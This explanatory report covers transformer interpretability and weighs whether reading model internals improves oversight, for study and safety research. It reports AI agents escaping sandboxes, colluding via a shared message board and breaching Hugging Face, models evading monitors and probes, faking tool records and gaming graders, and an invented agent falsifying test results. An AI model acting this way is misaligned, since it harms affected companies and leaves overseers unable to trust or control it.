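# Interpretability of transformer internals as a route to safer language models

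## How a transformer computes, and what can be inspected

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it. This report concerns language models, which take in text and assign a probability to everything that could come next. Nearly all of them use the transformer architecture, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Anyone running a transformer can record every number in it, but there are a great many. According to the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process any one piece of text.

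Training sets a model's parameters, also called weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and each prompt. A researcher with access to the model can save or overwrite either.

### From text to vectors

Given the prompt "Paris is in", a competent model should continue with "France". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V4). We assume here that each of the three words is one token. The embedding matrix holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vectors for these three. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro each vector has 7,168 entries, a length known as the model's width and written $d$. At this stage the vector for "in" is the same whatever text comes before it.

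These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that is kept for each token position and updated by every layer. Each layer contains an attention block and then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward block). Each block computes something from the current state and adds the result back. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93 layers and the same width, according to its model card. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and that by the last layer a single matrix multiplication turns it into a prediction.

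### Attention heads and MLP neurons

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. An attention block consists of many heads working in parallel, 128 of them per layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the position "in", a head multiplies that position's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at "Paris", "is" and "in" by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key for each. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, gives a score per position, and a function called softmax (defined below) converts the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds the following to the residual stream at $i$:

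$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

An attention head at "in" might put most of its weight on "Paris" and copy any information about the country from the residual stream there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that the attention formula has two separate parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head copies from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it copies and in what form. The attention weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to copy, and much of the attention then goes to an attention sink, usually the first token.

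An MLP block works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each with an input vector and an output vector. The neuron's activation is the dot product of its input vector with the current state, passed through a nonlinear function $g$ that, in a simple version, turns negative values into zero. The block then adds up all the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

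$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u, \qquad n_u = g(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x)$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a memory lookup, with the input vector as the pattern to match and the output vector as the content stored under it. By Elhage and colleagues' count, MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many recent models divide the neurons into groups called experts and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picks 6 of 384 experts and adds one that is always on, so it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

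The function $g$ also affects what can be inspected. If we rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to match, the output stays exactly the same, so there is no reason for entry number 512 of the stream to mean anything by itself. But $g$ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the output. This gives single neurons a better chance of standing for something recognisable. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting neurons in 2021 and mostly studied models without MLP blocks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that researchers had built to replace neurons.

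### The residual stream as a sum

Since blocks only ever add to the stream, its final state at a position is a plain sum of the token's embedding, the output of every head and the output of every MLP block:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}(x) + \sum_{\text{layers}} \text{MLP}(x)$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the final state is the token's logit, its score before conversion into a probability. Because the final state is the sum of the components' outputs, the logit for "France" can be split into one number per component. In an invented example, a logit of 6 might be the sum of 0.5 from the embedding, 2 from a head in a middle layer and 3.5 from a late MLP block. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution.

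Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

If the vocabulary held only "France", "Europe" and "Italy", with logits 6, 4 and 1, the probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A difference of 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as likely as another.

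The accounting covers only a component's direct effect. An early head may contribute almost nothing directly to the "France" logit and still be essential, because a later MLP block depends on what the head added to the residual stream. Researchers test for such indirect effects with ablation, in which they remove a component or direction, let the rest of the network run, and see what changes. A related method replaces the component's output with one recorded on another prompt. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model is processing "Rome is in", and substituting an MLP output saved from "Paris is in" flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". They also warn that setting an output to zero can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, and that later components sometimes compensate for the missing output.

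One complication with this sum is normalisation. Before each block, and again before the unembedding matrix, the model divides the state by a measure of its overall size, $r$, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. (Some versions also subtract the average entry.) The stream itself keeps growing, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that any single layer's share of it therefore shrinks with depth. Because $r$ depends on all the contributions together, the logits are not strictly a sum of independent parts. Researchers usually handle this as Elhage and colleagues describe, by treating $r$ as a constant recorded from the run and folding the learned weights into the next matrix. The split is then exact for that prompt, but it becomes harder to compare components whose outputs pass through different normalisation steps.

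The other complication is that some of the largest open models have recently stopped using a plain residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four vectors per position instead of one, and at every step it mixes them with a small matrix of nonnegative numbers before adding the new output. Kimi K3 uses a scheme called Attention Residuals, which Kimi describes as retrieving earlier representations selectively instead of accumulating them uniformly. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the input to each block is a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, with weights the model computes as it runs. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, for a small but consistent gain in quality. In both designs, a researcher can still write the final state as a combination of component outputs, but must also record the mixing weights. Methods that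 assume every output has a weight of one need adjusting.

### Generated text and the stages of training

To write more than one token, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs again. Current models often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. This reasoning is ordinary output, so it also becomes input for the tokens that follow. Kimi K3's model card includes an example in which the reasoning lists five numbers and the answer gives only three. If a user then asks for the other two, the model should be able to name them, because the software passes the earlier reasoning back along with the question.

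A model's weights come from two phases of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a body of text, which was 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This produces a base model, which post-training turns into a model that follows instructions. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using selected examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. It then trained a single model to match the specialists. If post-training doesn't change the architecture, a researcher can compare the base and post-trained models matrix by matrix.

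Black-box oversight relies only on a model's text and actions, while white-box oversight also uses its activations or weights. Anyone with enough hardware can apply white-box oversight to DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3, because their developers have published the weights. For a closed model, it requires the developer's cooperation.

### Concepts as directions

A vector with $d$ entries is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. If $u$ is a vector of length 1, the dot product $u \cdot x$ measures how far the point $x$ lies in the direction of $u$. Much of interpretability rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as such directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by giving each concept present its own vector $c_i$ and writing the internal state as their sum, $h = \sum_i c_i$. One internal state can therefore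 lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that scores high on "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn".

The idea grew out of a finding about word vectors in older networks, where the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman". The pattern was less general than that example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one.

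Probing and steering both follow directly from the hypothesis. A probe is a small classifier trained on internal activations to detect a labelled property, and a linear probe amounts to a direction and a threshold. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a concept can be measured along a direction from the claim that moving activations along that direction changes the concept. Existing proofs connecting the two claims cover only the last layer.

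The hypothesis that models represent concepts linearly has plenty of support for some concepts, but it is not true of all of them. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Two models that linearly encoded the relation between a country and its capital did not do so for companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often in text. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that predicts moves in Othello. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying stones as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying them as "mine" or "yours". The model had encoded the information linearly, but in different terms from those the researchers tried first.

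A space of 7,168 dimensions has only 7,168 mutually perpendicular directions, and a large model presumably tracks more concepts than that. But in so many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so many concepts can share the space with slight overlaps. Measuring one concept along its direction therefore also picks up a little of the others.

### Singular value decomposition

Matrices carry vectors from one part of the network to the next, and they amplify some directions far more than others. Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes this exact. Consider

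$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, comes out as (10, 0). The input (0.8, −0.6), also of length 1 and perpendicular to the first, comes out as (0, 1). So $W$ stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other at its original length, and the two outputs are again perpendicular. Every matrix has a set of input directions that behaves this way. SVD writes the matrix as

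$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$$

The columns $v_i$ of $V$ are the input directions, and the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are the output directions. $\Sigma$ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values $\sigma_i$ from largest to smallest, here 10 and 1. This list is the matrix's spectrum. Applying the matrix to $x$ means measuring how much of $x$ lies along each input direction, multiplying that amount by the corresponding singular value, and writing the result along the matching output direction.

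If the input is (4.6, −2.2), which is one unit of the first direction plus five units of the second, the output is (10, 5). The second part was five times as large as the first in the input but is half as large in the output. With a second singular value of 0.01, the output would be (10, 0.05), and the second part would be hard to notice from the output alone. A singular value of zero erases its direction. Attention heads erase many directions this way because they project the stream into a much smaller space. If that space has 128 dimensions, $W_O W_V$ has at most 128 nonzero singular values and discards everything in the stream outside the corresponding directions.

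The unembedding matrix of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 128,000 rows and 7,168 columns, so it has 7,168 singular values. One has to measure how quickly these values fall off. Elhage and colleagues did so for their own models with principal component analysis, which is SVD after subtracting the average. In the wider models, the spectrum of both the embedding and the unembedding vectors dropped quickly, so the vocabulary took up a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. They took the remaining dimensions to be free for layers to pass information to one another. Information in those dimensions has little effect on the logits or on the output of a logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer.

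## The argument that understanding internals makes models safer

Cancedda (2024) opens the conclusion of *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* by saying that a better understanding of how transformers work inside is "important to find strategies to make them safer". The paper studies Meta's Llama 2 models after pretraining only, and mainly explains how attention sinks arise. It does not test the safety claim or explain how the understanding would help.

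One could take the claim as a general bet on basic science, since people who understand a machine tend to find ways of improving it. That may well be right, but it is hard to test. A more definite version says that overseers can learn things from a model's internals that they would otherwise miss, and can use them to prevent harm. It rests on five premises:

1. A model's outputs and written reasoning can leave out what an overseer needs to know.
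2. The model's internals contain the missing information.
3. Researchers can read that information reliably enough.
4. Someone can act on the reading in a way that reduces harm.
5. The reduction in harm is worth more than the costs.

All five premises have to hold for the same task. A method might extract a model's knowledge of geography perfectly and still be useless for catching sabotage. The first four premises are empirical. The fifth is partly empirical but also depends on how one weighs very different harms.

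### What outputs and written reasoning leave out

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the monitor reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning to stop the agent before it causes harm. How well this can work depends on the agent's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well an overseer can work out from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is doing what it should.

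Written reasoning is useful evidence for two reasons. Hard problems take more steps than a model can complete before it produces its next token, so it has to write down intermediate results. Models have also been bad at controlling what they write. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere jointly recommended monitoring this reasoning, while warning that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that the opportunity to monitor it might not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models still had little control over their reasoning text.

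By December, however, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reports AISI's tests of frontier models before release. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes.

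In a second test, models had to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often they omit things in ordinary use. The test therefore shows that models can leave content out, but not whether any of them do so to hide something.

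In a third test, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes episodes in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all episodes. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of the episodes there ended in an undetected escape.

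The monitor in the sandbox test saw the models' actions but not their reasoning, so the 45% applies only to monitoring actions. The result shows that overseers need a second source of evidence, but that source could be the chain of thought rather than activations. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that took the most complicated sequences of actions.

The evidence on causes suggests that the trend will continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between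 eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress reduces monitorability as a side effect. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times and so allows more computation before each token. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

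A model can also need its written reasoning to complete a task and still leave out the important part. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process, meaning which steps the model took, from questions about influence, meaning why it gave its answer. An agent comparing two suppliers might have to write out every price to get the arithmetic right, yet never write down why it favours one supplier. Training can also make the reasoning harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to the known causes, which already included training against a monitor and accidentally letting graders see the reasoning.

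The most promising answer to all this is to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of post-training that rewards reasoning for having high mutual information with the model's output. The reward is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The method doesn't train against a monitor, since doing so might teach the model to fool it. It helped in all three model organisms tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict.

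If this works on frontier models, the case for interpretability becomes much less urgent. But three model organisms are a small sample, and the reward favours reasoning that predicts the output. A bad motive that leads to a normal-looking output adds little to that prediction, so the reward does little to encourage the model to reveal it. Experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, disagreed about whether monitoring actions, combined with safeguards such as blocking or rolling back suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm whatever the model was thinking, and some doubted that written reasoning is indispensable.

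The evidence therefore gives the first premise good but limited support. A model's outputs and written reasoning can leave out important things, and the newest models are better at working through problems without writing out their steps. We don't know how often they leave out something dangerous in real use. We would have reason to drop the premise if monitors that read only text and actions kept catching as many deliberately planted problems as monitors with full access to the model, even as models improved.

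### Whether the internals contain the missing information

In one sense they must. Let $Z$ be something an overseer wants to know, such as whether the model recognises that an action is forbidden. Let $A$ be all the activations in an episode and $T$ the text the model writes. The model produces $T$ from $A$, with some random choice among likely tokens, so $T$ can carry information about $Z$ only by way of $A$. Writing $I$ for mutual information, it follows that

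$$I(Z;T) \le I(Z;A)$$

The activations contain at least as much information about $Z$ as the text does. This is a theorem (the data processing inequality), but the argument also requires that some practical method can extract the information. An encrypted file, for example, contains its message, but someone without the key can't practically read it.

The activations being examined may also lack the relevant information. If a model would sabotage one particular kind of research project but is currently helping someone with a recipe, its activations may contain nothing related to sabotage. The tendency is in the weights, and an investigator unaware of what triggers it may not know where to look.

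In one published case from a frontier model, examining the internals clearly added to what the model's behaviour showed. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well in all 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that it might be in a test. Researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion, partly by comparing the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" with those for "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved, in 0 to 5% of scenarios under most settings and in up to 8 or 9% with some directions. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

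The model usually wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers could not learn from the text how it would behave without that suspicion, but the intervention gave them an estimate. The estimate was fairly reassuring, since even the worst setting was no worse than the previous model, at about 11%, and Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles. Still, a developer who relied on the behavioural score of zero would have been too optimistic.

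One success doesn't show how often internals hold usable information that the text lacks. A fair test would give one group of investigators the full text of many episodes and another group the text plus activations. Both groups would then predict what the model does next or under changed conditions. If the second group did no better across a wide range of dangerous behaviours, the premise would fail in practice, regardless of the theorem.

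### Reading it reliably enough

Current methods are weakest in the cases that matter most. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explaining its turn to more pragmatic goals in December 2025, wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, long reasoning and agents in complicated environments. Henry quotes this as part of the reason nobody used such tools in the Hugging Face incident described below. AISI's May report, which drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, also found that newer oversight methods are not yet mature enough to replace the ones that are weakening.

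A more basic worry is that a network with a trillion parameters may have no accurate description short enough for a person to understand. Every explanation would then leave a lot out, and the omitted part could include a dangerous mechanism. Progress elsewhere in AI may make this problem worse. AISI lists human-interpretable internal representations and text-based reasoning among the properties of today's systems that may not last as AI develops. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, researchers have more internal computation to explain and less written reasoning to check their explanations against.

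But most oversight tasks do not need a full description. An overseer may only want to know whether an agent's internals represent its action as breaking a rule, and a probe with a moderate error rate can help. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends the field on roughly these grounds. In remarks that Henry quotes, he describes interpretability as one layer in a larger defence and says it adds value if it "has some signal and is de-correlated" with the other layers.

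Adding an activation monitor to a text monitor helps only if it catches harmful episodes that the text monitor misses. Suppose the text monitor misses 20% of harmful episodes and the activation monitor misses 50%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same episode 10% of the time, which is half the text monitor's miss rate. If the activation monitor catches only episodes that the text monitor also catches, the combination still misses 20%. An activation monitor could therefore be worth having even if it is much less accurate than the text monitor on average. Determining this requires testing both on the same episodes, because separate accuracy figures don't show how much their errors overlap.

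Independence between monitors is also hardest to achieve when a model has learned to evade monitoring. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's recall, the share of real cases it catches, to zero. The attackers needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. An ordinary user has neither, but a developer who penalises a model during training for what a probe detects applies similar pressure, perhaps unintentionally. Detection rates measured on cooperative models are therefore a poor guide to how well probes work under that pressure, as the later section on trusting a reading discusses. Nanda's defence would fail if monitors built on internals missed the same episodes as text monitors.

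### Acting on a reading: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is probably the best-documented failure of oversight so far. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research produced it.

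The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified vulnerability. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

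The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet or to each other, but all of them could download software packages through a shared service called Artifactory. On July 8 an agent began leaving messages there in directory names, and other agents found them. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents had also reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory. On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers and then ran commands on them. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

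OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity took Artifactory down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the cyber evaluations on July 7, the day before the new message board appeared. It did not notice further suspicious activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the report as describing warnings that OpenAI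 missed or failed to act on.

Neither report indicates that anyone read the models' activations before or after the attack. OpenAI describes reviewing chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of training and evaluation runs. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either report. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers had no access either.

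The incident Henry cites as an argument for reading internals is, at least for prevention, a better argument for reading what the agents wrote. They described what they were doing, but no one read it in time. OpenAI found them "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated grader, and METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that an existing tool, which has a second model review risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI is judging its own systems in hindsight, but the transcripts make its conclusions plausible.

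Henry also argues that the written record was unreliable because the agents were trying to edit it. Around 7% of the transcripts METR examined did contain faked entries, but these were faked records of tool calls, in small experiments that were easy to spot. The agents made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, and one wondered whether its thoughts were even logged. METR suggests that OpenAI's policy of avoiding training on chains of thought may explain this. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because of that policy.

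The June alert illustrates a more general objection to the fourth premise. Everyone expects to see signs of hacking in a test of hacking ability, and the responders had already found the message board. An alarm based on activations would have gone to the same people. Besides isolating its test environments more strictly and expanding its monitoring and alignment training, OpenAI has changed what happens after an alarm. Its monitors should now notify staff within 30 minutes, and teams are expected to pause the experiment if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers. An interpretability tool would need all of these measures too, and without them it would have changed little in July.

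Understanding the agents' internals might have helped in the investigation afterwards. OpenAI and METR both had the agents' written reasoning, but their reports disagree about what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it, since many already believed their tasks were impossible and had worked out how to generate the flags. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would stop an agent that wants to steal them but not one that wants to fool the grader.

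METR's second problem was its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the reading to agents running on Sol. It found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. A probe might help in that position by providing an independent check on whether a model believes its own report.

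Such checks were possible in principle, because someone with the weights and a transcript can run the text through the model again and record the activations. The faked tool outputs would not invalidate the results, because they are what the agent read, but gaps in many of the transcripts would make the results incomplete. Although OpenAI had good reasons to lock away a model that had just attacked another company, a controlled arrangement for replaying transcripts would have let investigators test what the method adds.

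But replaying one agent would not have revealed the whole plan. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 runs that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The activations of an agent at the end of such a chain could show that it knew it was breaking the rules, but little about what the other agents were doing.

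The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit is better evidence that people can use a reading of a model's internals, since the researchers tested a suspicion about the model with an experiment and got a more realistic estimate of its behaviour. Showing that this reduces harm would require cases in which a developer delayed a release, retrained a model or stopped a run because a reading revealed something the model's text had not. If developers with good tools made the same decisions as developers without them, the fourth premise would be false, however accurate the tools were.

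### The costs

Cancedda acknowledges that a better understanding of models could also help people who want to do harm. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, researchers weakened the model's awareness of being tested, and it lost some of its good behaviour. Someone with the weights of an open model could similarly try to weaken the internal signals that make it refuse dangerous requests. Developers of closed models can keep such tools away from outsiders, so the risk is greatest for models with easy white-box access.

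Interpretability can also speed up AI progress in general. For example, Cancedda's paper finds that Llama 2 models still work fairly well when large parts of their internal signals are removed, and proposes using this to compress models, which would make them cheaper to run. A single proposal like this hardly matters. But if insights from interpretability led to models with lower perplexity, then according to OpenAI's findings, those models would also reason better without writing out their steps. Research meant to improve oversight would then have weakened the best form of oversight we have, which is reading what models write as they reason. Researchers could start to test whether this happens on a significant scale by tracing which efficiency improvements in large models came out of interpretability research.

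False reassurance is probably the more serious cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit that finds such aims half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the aim is there falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.5}{0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.90} \approx 5.3\%$$

That is an improvement, but a developer who treats the clean result as proof of safety and gives the model much more freedom could easily end up worse off than with no audit. If the method can't detect that kind of aim, a clean result leaves the chance at 10%. The remedy is to publish an estimate of how much a method misses alongside its findings, but nobody knows that number for hidden aims in frontier models. Text-based monitoring can mislead in the same way, so this counts against interpretability only where people trust its results more than they should,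 which pictures of a model's "thoughts" may well encourage.

Finally, money and skilled people could go to other safety work instead. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days just to analyse text. After the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products. That fix required no understanding of the models' internals. It might not work on a model that is deliberately hiding something, but nobody has shown that interpretability would work on one either. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could give two teams the same budget and the same secretly flawed models, let only one team examine the models' internals, and measure which team prevents more harm.

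## Kinds of understanding and the oversight tasks they serve

How well an overseer needs to understand a model depends on what the understanding is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This definition covers a wide range of abilities. Nobody can predict a large language model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs, but a practical goal might be as modest as choosing which transcripts a person should read. People who disagree about whether researchers "understand" language models often have different ends of this range in mind.

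### A falsified test result

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a date-handling bug in a program and run the project's 212 tests. One test still fails, so the agent edits the results file to show a pass and reports that everything works. Someone notices a week later. The developer's researchers have the weights and the transcript, so they rerun the agent many times from the moment the test failed, and it falsifies the result in 60% of the reruns. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The researchers could now try to understand at least five different things.

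The researchers might begin with content, meaning what the agent's internal states represent. A state $h$ represents a variable $Z$, such as whether the agent is knowingly reporting something false, if a simple function of $h$ predicts $Z$ on inputs not used to find the function. A probe that fires on falsified reports may only be detecting that a test failed recently. The researchers should therefore also test it on honest reports of failed tests, and on false reports that the agent made in good faith because a tool misinformed it. If the probe still gets these right, the state probably represents knowing falsification.

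A state can represent something without influencing what the model does next, so causal role is a separate matter. Let $h_Z$ be the part of the state that carries $Z$. It has a causal role in the behaviour $Y$ if changing it, and nothing else, changes how likely $Y$ is:

$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(h_Z = z)) \neq P(Y \mid \text{do}(h_Z = z'))$$

The "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for cases where it occurs. Suppose they remove the probe's direction and the agent still falsifies the result in 60% of reruns. The agent represents internally that its report is false, so the probe still works well for detecting falsification, but this representation doesn't affect what the agent does. The researchers then find another direction that is active when the agent expects nobody to look beyond the summary. Removing it cuts the rate to 10%, while removing random directions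 has no effect. The expectation of a superficial check is therefore one cause of the falsification.

Knowing the mechanism means knowing the steps by which the model gets from its input to its behaviour. An account of the mechanism describes a series of intermediate states, each a function of the input and the earlier states, $m_k = f_k(x, m_1, \dots, m_{k-1})$. Evidence for the account comes from altering any one of these states and finding that the later ones change as predicted. Here the researchers might find that some components detect the failed test, others detect the superficial check, and a late MLP block promotes editing the file only when both are active. They could then predict, without having tested it, that the same agent would also falsify an expense report or a laboratory record when a required value is missing and the check is superficial.

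Another approach is to ask what training changed. Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ be the weights before and after a stage of training. The aim is to find the part of $\theta_1 - \theta_0$ that accounts for a change in behaviour. The best evidence is that adding this part to the old model produces the behaviour and subtracting it from the new model removes the behaviour. Suppose that the agent almost always reported failures honestly before reinforcement learning, and that adding the changes reinforcement learning made to three layers causes the old version to falsify half of its results. The researchers look for training tasks that pushed those layers in this direction, and find several with a grader that read only the summary line, so they know to repair that grader.

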